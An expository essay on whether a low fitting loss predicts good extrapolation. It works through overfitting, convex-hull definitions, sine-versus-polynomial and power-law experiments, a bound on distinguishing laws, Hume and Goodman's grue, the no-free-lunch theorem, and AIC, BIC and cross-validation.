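# Whether a low fitting loss predicts good extrapolation, and when it misleads

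## What a fitting loss measures and what extrapolation requires

A fitting loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the data it was fitted to. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of those data, such as forecasting next decade's population from the last century's census counts. Someone who sees that a model fits its data closely may conclude that it will also be accurate outside that range. This conclusion is sometimes correct and sometimes badly wrong, and the loss can be equally low in both cases.

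### Fitting a model and scoring it

Regression is the estimation, from examples, of how a numerical output depends on one or more inputs. James and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, write the relationship as

Y = f(X) + ε

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the output, f for a fixed but unknown function (the true law) and ε for random error that averages zero. In one of their data sets X is the advertising budget in each of 200 markets and Y is sales. To estimate f, a modeller picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and looks for the parameter values that bring the outputs close to the observed data. The family of straight lines y = a + bx has two parameters. A large neural network has billions, and a computer adjusts them in many small steps. That process is training, and the fitting loss then goes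 by the name of training loss.

The usual loss in regression is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²

Here f̂ is the fitted model and n is the number of data points. The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the measurements and the model's outputs. Suppose the measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2, and the model is y = 2x. Its outputs are 2, 4 and 6, so the gaps are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and their squares are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. The mean squared error is 0.06 / 3 = 0.02.

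Even if y = 2x is the true law, its loss is not zero, because the measurements contain random error. The true law's loss is the noise floor, here 0.02. Over many measurements, it approaches the variance of ε, which James and colleagues call the irreducible error.

A fitted model can still score below the floor on its own data. Adjusting the line's slope to minimize the loss gives a slope of 2.036 and lowers the loss to 0.014. A parabola, which has three parameters, can pass through all three points exactly, for a loss of zero. Both changes reduce the loss by fitting the random error, without bringing the model closer to y = 2x.

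### Random held-out data and overfitting

Overfitting means fitting the random error in the data, which lowers the fitting loss and raises the error on new data from the same range. According to the course notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, the fitting loss of a linear model fitted by least squares is lower than its error on fresh measurements at the same inputs by 2σ²p/n on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of parameters and n the number of data points. If the true law is in the family, the expected fitting loss is therefore σ²(1 − p/n). With one parameter and three data points, that is two thirds of the noise floor σ², and the 0.014 above is 70% of it.

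The standard protection is random held-out data. Before fitting, the modeller sets aside a random part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and then computes the loss on the part set aside. Murray and Onken (2019), in *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, show the check at work on polynomials of rising degree. The fitting loss falls all the way up, as it must, since a polynomial can always imitate one of lower degree by setting its extra coefficients to zero. The held-out error is lowest at degree five, and the curve of degree nine shows clear signs of overfitting. (Penalties for complexity are another defence, with problems of their own.)

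A random split draws the held-out points from the same range as the training points, in the same proportions. The held-out score therefore estimates the error on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether future data will be of that kind. Murray and Onken call the premise that test data match the data of interest "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". They add that a model with a low test error need not reflect the structure of the real system, and may do poorly when someone uses it in other ways.

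### Inside and outside the training range

The training range is the region of inputs, or the period of time, that the fitted data cover. Prediction inside it is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation. The extrapolation error is the model's average error on inputs outside the range, and it helps to write it next to the fitting loss:

fitting loss = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))², over n training inputs inside the range

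extrapolation error = (1/m) Σ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))², over m inputs outside the range

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, draw the same contrast between an average over the training sample and an average over a different test distribution. The two averages have the same form and use the same f̂, but they share no inputs. Fitting constrains the function at the training inputs. Its values beyond them depend on the family of functions the modeller chose and on the fitting method.

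The parabola through the three points, y = 0.25x² + 1.05x + 0.8, has zero fitting loss but extrapolates poorly. At x = 2.5, between two of the measurements, it gives 4.99, close to the true law's value of 5. At x = 10, it gives 36.3, while the true law gives 20.

With a single input, a point is outside the training data if it is below the smallest training value or above the largest. With several inputs, the most common definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Requiring a point to be inside the hull is stricter than requiring each variable to be within its own range. For example, if the taller people in a sample are also the heavier ones, someone as tall as the tallest and as light as the lightest is within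 both ranges but outside the hull.

When there are many inputs, this definition can class almost every new point as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. As a rule of thumb, that is about 50 points for 20 inputs, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. This happens because volume in high dimensions gathers near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of a disc's area but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

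The same happens with real data. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal features that a trained image network computes from photographs and kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. With 10 features, 90% of test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Yet such networks classify new photographs well. If extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, nearly everything these networks do is extrapolation, and the word no longer separates safe predictions from risky ones. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the field needs better definitions.

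One reply is that the hull was computed in the wrong space. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last internal layer to eight or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that most test images were inside the hull of the compressed training data. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. This is consistent with the observation by Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, that a point just outside the hull may be closer to training data than a point in a large gap inside it.

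So the convex hull is a good guide to what counts as extrapolation when there are a few inputs, but a poor one when there are hundreds. For a single input such as a date, the choice of definition hardly matters, because 2050 is outside a record that ends in 2020 under any of them. For a photograph, it is more useful to ask whether it differs from the training data in a way that affects the output.

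### Why a model can pass the held-out check and still extrapolate badly

Overfitting often spoils extrapolation, as it did with the parabola. But a model can also extrapolate badly without overfitting, and then testing it on randomly held-out data won't reveal the problem.

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, tested this with a simulated pendulum. They trained three kinds of model on 1,000 slightly noisy points, with the angle and the angular velocity each between −2 and 2. On new points from the same square, all three had errors about the size of the noise, so the usual check gave no reason to prefer one over another. On points outside the square, up to twice as far from its centre, an ordinary neural network and a kernel method (a smooth curve-fitting technique) both failed badly. A network that could build formulas out of sines, cosines and products remained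 accurate because it had found the pendulum's actual equation.

More training data from the same range can improve accuracy within that range much more than beyond it. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5, a neural network for tables of numbers, on problems whose answers follow from a known calculation. As the training table grew from 32 rows to 2,048, the share of exactly right answers rose from 16.0% to 62.0% on a random split, but only from 3.0% to 8.2% on inputs beyond the training range. Requiring exact answers is a strict test, though, and the out-of-range outputs did follow the general trend of the correct ones.

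A model can have the right equations, fit the data well and still extrapolate badly. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic and fitted the same equations that had generated it to the early case counts. The equations have two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 1.1 per day and D = 1 day. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 0.4% at the peak of the second. Even without noise, the early data don't contain the information needed to forecast the peak.

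A fitting loss can therefore be low for three reasons. The model may be the true law with well-determined parameters. It may be a flexible substitute that is accurate only where there are data. Or it may have fitted the noise.

| What the model has | Fitting loss | Error on random held-out data | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true law | Near the noise floor | Near the noise floor | Near the noise floor |
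| A flexible substitute | Near the noise floor | Near the noise floor | Often large |
| Memorised noise | Below the noise floor | Above the noise floor | Often large |

Testing on random held-out data can reveal that a model has memorised noise, but it does not separate the true law from other functions that fit well, and a flexible family contains many of these. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) shows that there are infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree that nearly coincide inside the hull of the data and differ outside it. Some pairs of laws, such as a sine wave and a suitable polynomial, agree so closely over a limited range that they cannot be reliably distinguished using noisy data from that range.

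In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a similar classification of the rules a network can learn. In one example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned to go by position.

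### A low loss as evidence

Mathematical guarantees have the same gap. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes the typical result, in which the error on new data is at most a constant times the error on data like the training data, plus a term for the distance between the two distributions. Driving the loss to zero removes only the first term. More generally, Engelke and colleagues point out that regions without data supply no information, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

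Such assumptions can be reasonable, and they can be enough for good extrapolation. Adcock and colleagues prove that for certain very smooth functions that depend only weakly on most of their inputs, the error outside the training range also shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. How far outside the range this holds depends on how smooth the function is. In their experiments, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a simulation of fluid flow, the error outside the range fell with more data, though more slowly than the error inside. A structural assumption is anything that a modeller assumes, or that is built into a learning method, about the form of the law, and the loss alone is not enough to tell whether it is true.

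How much a low loss should raise our confidence in predictions beyond the data depends on how often a wrong model would have scored as well. Suppose we give a model a 10% chance of having the true law before we see its loss, and the true law would certainly produce a loss this low. If a wrong model from the same family would reach that loss 90% of the time, the low loss raises the chance only to 11%. If a wrong model would reach it 1% of the time, the chance rises to 92%.

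## A sine wave and a polynomial that fit the same data

One pair of laws that nearly coincide over a limited range is the function sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

T₉(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

At x = 0 this polynomial has the same value and first nine derivatives as sin x, so the two curves separate slowly at first as x moves away from 0.

| x | sin x | T₉(x) |
|---|---|---|
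| π/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| π | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 |
| 5 | −0.959 | 0.090 |
| 2π | 0.000 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0.000 | 796 |

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this sine wave and polynomial in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. The root-mean-square gap between the curves is 0.0016 between −π and π, about 0.2% of the sine's size. Between π and 3π, the gap is about 230.

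### One network, two kinds of input

They trained a neural network on 128 noiseless values of sin x from −π to π, then tested it from π to 3π. The network had five hidden layers of 256 units and took x as its only input. They also trained a network of the same design on the same data, but with sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. They then tried both kinds of input with TabPFN, the pretrained network from the previous section that works on tables of numbers. TabPFN takes the example points as part of its input, and its weights stay the same from one problem to the next.

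| Model | Input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These percentages are the average size of the error divided by the average size of the true value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. Outside the training range, the network with x as its input did worse than that. Its average error was about 1 on a wave that runs from −1 to 1, even though its training loss was indistinguishable from the other network's.

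For any x, the pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius 1. As x runs from −π to π, the point travels once around the circle, so the training data cover all of it. As x continues from π to 3π, the point travels around again. For instance, x = 4 gives the same point as x = 4 − 2π ≈ −2.28, which is inside the training range. Every test input therefore lands on or next to a training input, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. The network with x as its input has to extend its curve beyond the training range. Its units level off for large inputs, so the curve eventually levels off too (networks made of ReLU units continue in straight lines instead).

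In this experiment, Aguilar and colleagues more or less gave the network the answer, since sin x was one of its inputs. Ordinary linear regression on the same two inputs had an error of 0.0% both inside and outside the training range. But the method also works when the answer is not among the inputs. For the target sin x · cos 2x, they supplied sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The target contains a sin 3x term, which no weighted sum of those four inputs can produce, and linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the training range. A network, which can combine its inputs in nonlinear ways, had an error of 2.5%. Choosing these inputs built in the assumption that the law repeats every 2π, which is more general than the answer itself.

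That assumption is harmful when it is false. The network with sin x and cos x has an error of 99.8% against T₉ from π to 3π, because its outputs stay close to the range from −1 to 1 while the polynomial climbs to almost 800.

Pretraining can build in a similar assumption without anyone choosing it for the problem. TimesFM, a network pretrained to forecast time series, continued the sine data with an error of 8.9% and no special inputs. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it points from the polynomial, it still produced something close to a sine wave. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had generated the data.

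The assumed frequency also has to be accurate. In a related test with two periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency 10% too low, so that one full period moved a point 324 degrees around the circle instead of 360. The root-mean-square error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, almost half the error of a network with no periodic inputs (0.554). Inside the range, the error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the right one. That difference is within the variation between runs, so the error inside the range did not reveal that the frequency was wrong.

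### A power law and an exponential

Aguilar and colleagues repeated the exercise with noisy data and two growth functions, the power law y = x² and the exponential y = 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. At x = 1.5, the power law gives 2.25 and the exponential gives 2, but at x = 10 they give 100 and 262,144. The training data were 150 points between x = 1 and x = 2, with random errors of standard deviation 0.2, and the test range was x = 2 to x = 10.

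Taking logarithms turns both power laws and exponentials into straight lines. For a power law y = axᵇ, log y = log a + b log x, so plotting log y against log x gives a line. For an exponential y = ae^(bx), log y = log a + bx, so plotting log y against x gives a line. The modeller commits to one of these laws by deciding whether to take the logarithm of x.

| True law | Straight line through | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
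|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log y against log x | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | log y against x | 3.2% | Over 9,999% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against x | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | log y against log x | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The right choice fit a little better inside the range, but someone who had tried only the wrong one would probably have accepted its 3% error. Even the right choice leaves some error when the law is exponential, because a small mistake in the slope compounds. If the fitted slope is off by 0.01, the prediction at x = 10 is off by about 9%.

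Choosing the right variables was not enough. With data from x², a neural network using log x and log y still had an error of 83.3% beyond the training range, and TabPFN had one of 85.4%. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test data. The logarithm brings the test points closer to the training range but, unlike the circle, doesn't bring them inside it. The model still has to extrapolate, and it does so correctly only if it continues in a straight line, as linear regression always does. Aguilar and colleagues found the same contrast between regression and networks on the real orbits of exoplanets. The structural assumption therefore includes the inputs, the scale of the output and the family of functions, which have to fit together.

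### A limit on every test inside the training range

How much data would it take to tell two such laws apart? Suppose that one of two known laws, P₁ or P₂, generated n data points. The inputs are a random sample from the training range, and the measurements contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the two laws over the training range. A test is any rule that takes the data and names one of the laws. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues is that, for every test,

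min over k = 1, 2 of Pr(the test names Pₖ when Pₖ is true) ≤ Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In words, a test has one success rate when P₁ is true and another when P₂ is true, and the lower of the two rates cannot exceed the right-hand side. The lower rate is the one to look at because a rule that always names P₁ is right every time P₁ is true, without having learned anything from the data.

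The proof treats the n measurements as the coordinates of a single point in n-dimensional space. Each law predicts a position for that point, and the noise scatters the actual point around the true position equally in all directions. The best rule is to choose the law whose predicted position is nearer to the actual point. The two positions are about √n · ε apart, so this rule is correct when the noise moves the point less than √n · ε / 2 towards the wrong position, which has probability Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)).

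The squared distance from the data to a law's predicted position is n times that law's mean squared error. Choosing the law whose predicted position is nearer to the data therefore means choosing the one with the lower loss. The limit applies to any criterion computed from the same data, including cross-validation, so a more refined score wouldn't help.

Suppose the gap between the laws is a twentieth of the noise, so ε/σ = 0.05. With 100 points, the right-hand side is Φ(10 × 0.05 / 2) = Φ(0.25), or about 60%, not much better than a coin toss. With 1,000 points it is 79%. For the bound to allow 95%, √n · 0.05 / 2 must reach 1.645, which takes about 4,300 points. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. The loss is uninformative here because the wrong law's expected loss is σ² + ε², only 0.25% above the noise floor. In terms of the odds at the end of the previous section, 100 such points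 typically multiply the odds on the true law by about 1.13, which raises a 10% chance to 11%.

The bound rules nothing out in the sine experiment, because the data contain no noise and the right-hand side goes to 100% as σ goes to zero. A single exact measurement at x = π is enough to distinguish the two laws, since the sine gives 0 there and the polynomial gives 0.007. The bound is also of little use in the power-law experiment, where the gap is nearly as large as the noise and 150 points are plenty to tell the two known laws apart.

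The sine experiment shows that data can contain enough information to identify the law even when the fitting procedure fails to use it. The network was not restricted to the two formulas, and training settled on a curve that matched neither the sine (155.9% error) nor the polynomial (100.6%). Its average error inside the training range was about 0.002, roughly the gap between the two laws, so even this very good fit was too coarse to tell them apart. Cross-validation also selected a polynomial over the sine in some trials of a model-selection experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, although those data too were precise enough to separate the candidates.

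A little noise makes the sine and the polynomial indistinguishable in practice. The bound implies that with 128 random points and noise of standard deviation 0.036, less than 4% of the wave's height, no test could guarantee being right more than about 60% of the time. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, guaranteeing 95% accuracy would require at least about 42,000 points.

This limit applies to the data alone, and a modeller may have other knowledge. Someone who knows that the measurements come from a tide or a pendulum making small swings can choose the sine and be right. But that knowledge came from earlier observations, and it is fair to ask why the pattern in them should continue.

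### Hume's question and Goodman's "grue"

David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that experience gives certain information only about the particular objects and period we observed. He asked why, if bread has nourished us in the past, we should expect other bread to nourish us at another time.

Hume considered two possible answers and rejected both. A logical proof is impossible because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. For example, we can clearly conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Using an argument from experience, such as that the future has resembled the past so far, is "evidently going in a circle" because any such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume still thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience,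 but he argued that our confidence in it does not rest on a chain of reasoning.

Even if we assume that the future will resemble the past, we still have to decide in what respect, because the sine and the polynomial both resemble the data between −π and π. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Goodman, 1954) illustrates this problem with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If their being green supports the prediction that the next emerald examined after t will be green, their being grue seems to support equally well the prediction that it will be blue.

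Goodman argued that whether a word has a date in its definition depends on the vocabulary we start from. He was answering the objection that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition includes a date, while "green" is a simple description. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its reverse, "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise), would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and would think that "green" was the word with a date in it.

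As in Goodman's example, which of the two curves looks simpler depends on the terms used to write them. The polynomial T₉ has five terms in powers of x, while the sine has infinitely many. If we use sin x and cos x instead, the sine is a single term and the polynomial has no finite formula. A modeller who chooses the inputs is therefore also choosing which continuation looks simple. This example is less contrived than Goodman's, since scientists use both sine waves and polynomials all the time, while nobody outside philosophy uses the word "grue".

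Goodman also considered the reply that background knowledge settles the matter. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect other pieces to do so, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, we don't expect the others to be. Presumably this is because we know that samples of one material tend to be alike, and that men in an audience differ in how many older brothers they have. Goodman accepted that we use such knowledge, but it consists of generalisations too. He wrote that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere", so we still need some reason to generalise over "pieces of the same material" and not over "things that are of the same material or on my desk".

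In practice, we still often have very good grounds for choosing between green and grue, or between the sine and the polynomial. Goodman argues that these grounds don't come from how well each hypothesis matches the observations, since both match them equally well.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert gave a mathematical version of this scepticism, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a simple example. Suppose someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Any rule the person follows will be right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three, and never in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is right half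 the time, whether it expects the past to continue or expects the opposite.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning algorithms that sort items into two classes. Averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the items, every algorithm has an error rate of 50% on items outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that, without assumptions about the world, cross-validation has no better formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the worst validation score. (He was careful to add that he was not describing how algorithms perform in practice.)

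This argument depends mainly on the equal weighting. If every labelling of the remaining items is equally likely whatever the training data show, then nothing observed has any bearing on anything unobserved. Critics objected early on that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that users of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden of proof is Wolpert's, because he introduced the equal weighting and gave no good reason for it. Their weaker conclusion, which doesn't need equal weighting, is that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

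Proposition 1 resembles Wolpert's theorem but requires only two candidate functions, which can be as smooth and simple as we like. Wolpert's theorem averages over all labellings, most of which have no pattern. If we assume that similar inputs have similar outputs, his theorem no longer applies, and learning within the training range becomes possible. But that assumption doesn't help us choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are smooth and have short formulas.

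Aguilar and colleagues point out that measurements a little beyond π would quickly distinguish the sine from the polynomial, whereas in Wolpert's setting extra measurements settle only the items they cover and leave everything else at 50%. The bound in Proposition 1 loosens as the sample size n grows and eventually becomes uninformative, while Wolpert's result is the same for any amount of data that leaves some items out.

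I.e., a person can reject Wolpert's patternless universe, as nearly everyone does, and still face the problem of the two curves.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it misdescribes how most learning methods work. The theorem treats an algorithm as something that turns data into predictions, but many standard methods also need a model, meaning a set of candidate functions or prior probabilities that the user supplies. Such a method should be judged by how well it uses the model it is given, rather than by whether it works well in every possible world.

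With enough random training examples, picking the candidate with the lowest fitting loss reliably gives a rule close to the best. Suppose there are N candidate classification rules and n examples. The chosen rule's expected error rate on new examples exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(log N / (2n)), which is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. Picking the candidate with the highest loss just as reliably gives a rule close to the worst. In this sense a low loss is better than a high one, and anyone with reason to think the candidates include a good rule has reason to trust the method.

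As Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, this guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. For zero extrapolation error, Aguilar and colleagues give a stronger condition on the model. The family must contain a function that equals the true law at every input, inside and outside the training range, and noiseless data must be enough to identify it. For example, every wave of the form A sin(x + φ) is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x. If the true law is such a wave, two exact measurements determine both weights, and so the whole curve, unless their x values differ by a whole multiple of π.

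Neither result gives a reason to believe the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) allows a justification relative to a model but no absolute justification for any model. If we defend the model by pointing to earlier evidence, we depend on further assumptions to interpret that evidence, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

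The philosopher Elliott Sober's response to Hume makes the problem more manageable in practice. Hume wrote as though all reasoning from experience depended on the single assumption that nature is uniform. Sober replied that every inference depends on some assumption, but not all on the same one. For the sine data, the assumption is that this quantity repeats every 2π. A modeller can investigate that by measuring beyond π, or by finding out what produces the wave.

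## Choosing among fitted curves by simplicity and validation

A modeller often has several curves that fit well and no measurements beyond the training range. The modeller usually corrects each curve's loss for its flexibility, or estimates its error on held-out data, and then chooses the curve with the best score. Both methods protect against overfitting, but a curve can extrapolate badly without overfitting.

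### Why extra parameters always lower the loss

Two families of curves are nested if the larger one contains every curve in the smaller one, as the polynomials of degree seven or less contain the cubics. The larger family's best fit can't have a higher loss than the smaller family's, and with noisy data its loss is practically always lower, because the best values of the extra coefficients are almost never exactly zero.

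The formula for the expected fitting loss, σ²(1 − k/n) for k parameters, gives the size of the drop. It comes from treating the n measurements as a single point in n-dimensional space, as in the proof about telling two laws apart. The curves in a polynomial family with k coefficients form a flat k-dimensional surface, and least squares picks the point on it nearest to the data. Noise displaces the data by an average squared distance of σ² in each of the n directions, and the fit follows the part of the displacement that lies along the surface. Each extra parameter therefore takes about σ² off the sum of squared gaps, even if it corresponds to nothing in the true law.

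Suppose a modeller fits 50 points and gets a mean squared error of 0.040 with a cubic and 0.036 with a seventh-degree polynomial. If the true law is a cubic, fitting the noise could explain nearly all of this 10% drop. The expected losses would be σ²(1 − 4/50) = 0.92σ² for the cubic and σ²(1 − 8/50) = 0.84σ² for the seventh-degree polynomial, where σ² is the noise variance. That ratio would bring 0.040 down to about 0.0365.

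### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a general correction for this effect, now known as the Akaike information criterion or AIC. For a regression with normally distributed noise it is, up to a constant,

AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2k

where k is the number of parameters, and the model with the lowest value wins. The 2k comes from the average gap of 2σ²k/n between a linear model's fitting loss and its error on fresh measurements. Adding that gap back to the loss, with the MSE standing in for the unknown σ², gives MSE × (1 + 2k/n). Since ln(1 + z) is close to z when z is small, n times the logarithm of this is about n ln(MSE) + 2k.

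Gideon Schwarz proposed a stricter penalty in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(MSE) + k ln n

With 50 points, ln n is 3.9, so each parameter costs about twice as much as under AIC.

| | Cubic | Seventh-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 8 |
| Mean squared error | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| n ln(MSE) | −160.9 | −166.2 |
| AIC | −152.9 | −150.2 |
| BIC | −145.3 | −134.9 |

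The cubic scores better on both AIC and BIC. The seventh-degree polynomial would need a loss below about 0.034 to beat the cubic on AIC, and below about 0.029 to beat it on BIC.

The two penalties differ because the criteria have different aims. Shalizi's *Model Selection* points out that the "best" model class can mean two different things, the one that contains the truth (or comes closest to it) or the one that will predict best on new data. AIC estimates predictive error, while BIC approximates the probability of the data under each family, averaged over the family's possible parameter values. If the true family is among the candidates, BIC will almost certainly select it given enough data, but AIC still has about a 16% chance of preferring a family with one superfluous parameter, however large the sample.

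Cross-validation estimates the error on new data directly, without a penalty formula. In the five-fold version, the modeller divides the data at random into five parts, fits the model to four of them and computes its error on the fifth. The modeller repeats this until each part has served once as the test set, then averages the five errors to get the score. In large samples, the version that leaves out one point at a time tends to choose the same model as AIC.

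Cross-validation also doesn't rely on the parameter count, which can be a poor measure of flexibility. The curve y = A sin(Bx) has two parameters, like a straight line, but with a high enough frequency B it can pass close to almost any set of points whose heights are between −A and A. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung warn psychologists that a model can fit well because of properties such as this flexibility, which have nothing to do with the process under study.

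### What the scores leave out

The formulas for AIC and BIC use only the number of points, the number of parameters and the loss, so the scores don't depend on where the predictions will be. The cubic's AIC is −152.9 whether the modeller wants a prediction just past the last data point or a hundred times further out. Scores from cross-validation, or any other check on random held-out data, don't depend on where the predictions will be either.

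A power law and an exponential each have two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally, and selecting by either criterion means selecting the curve with the lower loss.

When the penalties do differ, they can favour the wrong model. Suppose the true law is the polynomial T₉, and a modeller has 128 measurements between −π and π with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A weighted sum of sin x and cos x has two parameters, and a general ninth-degree polynomial has ten. The eight extra parameters lower n ln(MSE) by about 8.4 on average but add 16 to the penalty, so AIC favours the sine wave by about 8 points on average. The sine wave is a sensible choice between −π and π because it fits less of the noise, but beyond π it leads to the large errors described earlier.

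If the sine had been the true law, the same preference for fewer parameters would have led to the right answer. A small number of parameters helps extrapolation when the simple family happens to contain the true law, and is no protection otherwise. (A 1960 forecast of world population used a curve with only three parameters and still failed.)

### Forster and Sober on why simplicity matters

Philosophers have long asked why scientists should prefer simple curves. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) argued that the data can support one form of curve over another, because Akaike's result shows how to use the data to estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict. On the traditional view, the data don't indicate what form a curve should take, so the choice depends on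 simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory.

In their account, a family of curves is simpler when it has fewer adjustable parameters. Simplicity matters because a family with more parameters fits more of the noise, so its best-fitting member predicts new data less accurately than its loss suggests. A scientist can therefore prefer the cubic to the seventh-degree polynomial without believing that nature is simple or that cubics are more likely to be true. The same reasoning favours the more complex family if it lowers the loss by enough.

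Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for this account, the sub-family problem. After fitting the seventh-degree polynomial, a modeller could propose a new family containing only that fitted curve. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it incurs no penalty, and its AIC of −166.2 beats the cubic's −152.9 even though the curve is no better than before. According to *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* (2022), trading fit against simplicity gives good results only among models that we have some positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. The one-member family fails this condition because the modeller found it by fitting those data.

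The philosopher John Norton goes further in a chapter also titled *Model Selection*. He denies that any universal principle of parsimony can guide inference, and argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. This fits the earlier tide example, where the reason to prefer the sine was what we know about tides, not how few parameters the sine has.

Akaike's theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, with the same law, noise and distribution of inputs. It therefore doesn't apply when the inputs move to a new range, even if the law stays the same.

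Forster pointed out in 2000 that standard selection methods, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, mainly deal with sampling error in the estimated parameters, which is different from extrapolation error. If a preference for simplicity also helps to control extrapolation error, Forster argued, then these methods implement Occam's razor incompletely, because they account only for the benefit of simplicity to parameter estimation. The suggestion is tentative, and the example above is a reason for caution, because there the simpler curve was the one that extrapolated badly.

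### Prediction and accommodation

The sub-family problem arises because the modeller chose the curve after seeing the data. This is one form of an older dispute about whether a theory earns more support by predicting an observation than by accommodating it, i.e. being fitted to it afterwards. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that successful predictions count for more, while John Stuart Mill thought they mostly impressed the uninformed. Those who side with Mill argue that the theory, the observation and the logical relation between them are the same in both cases, so it shouldn't matter which came first.

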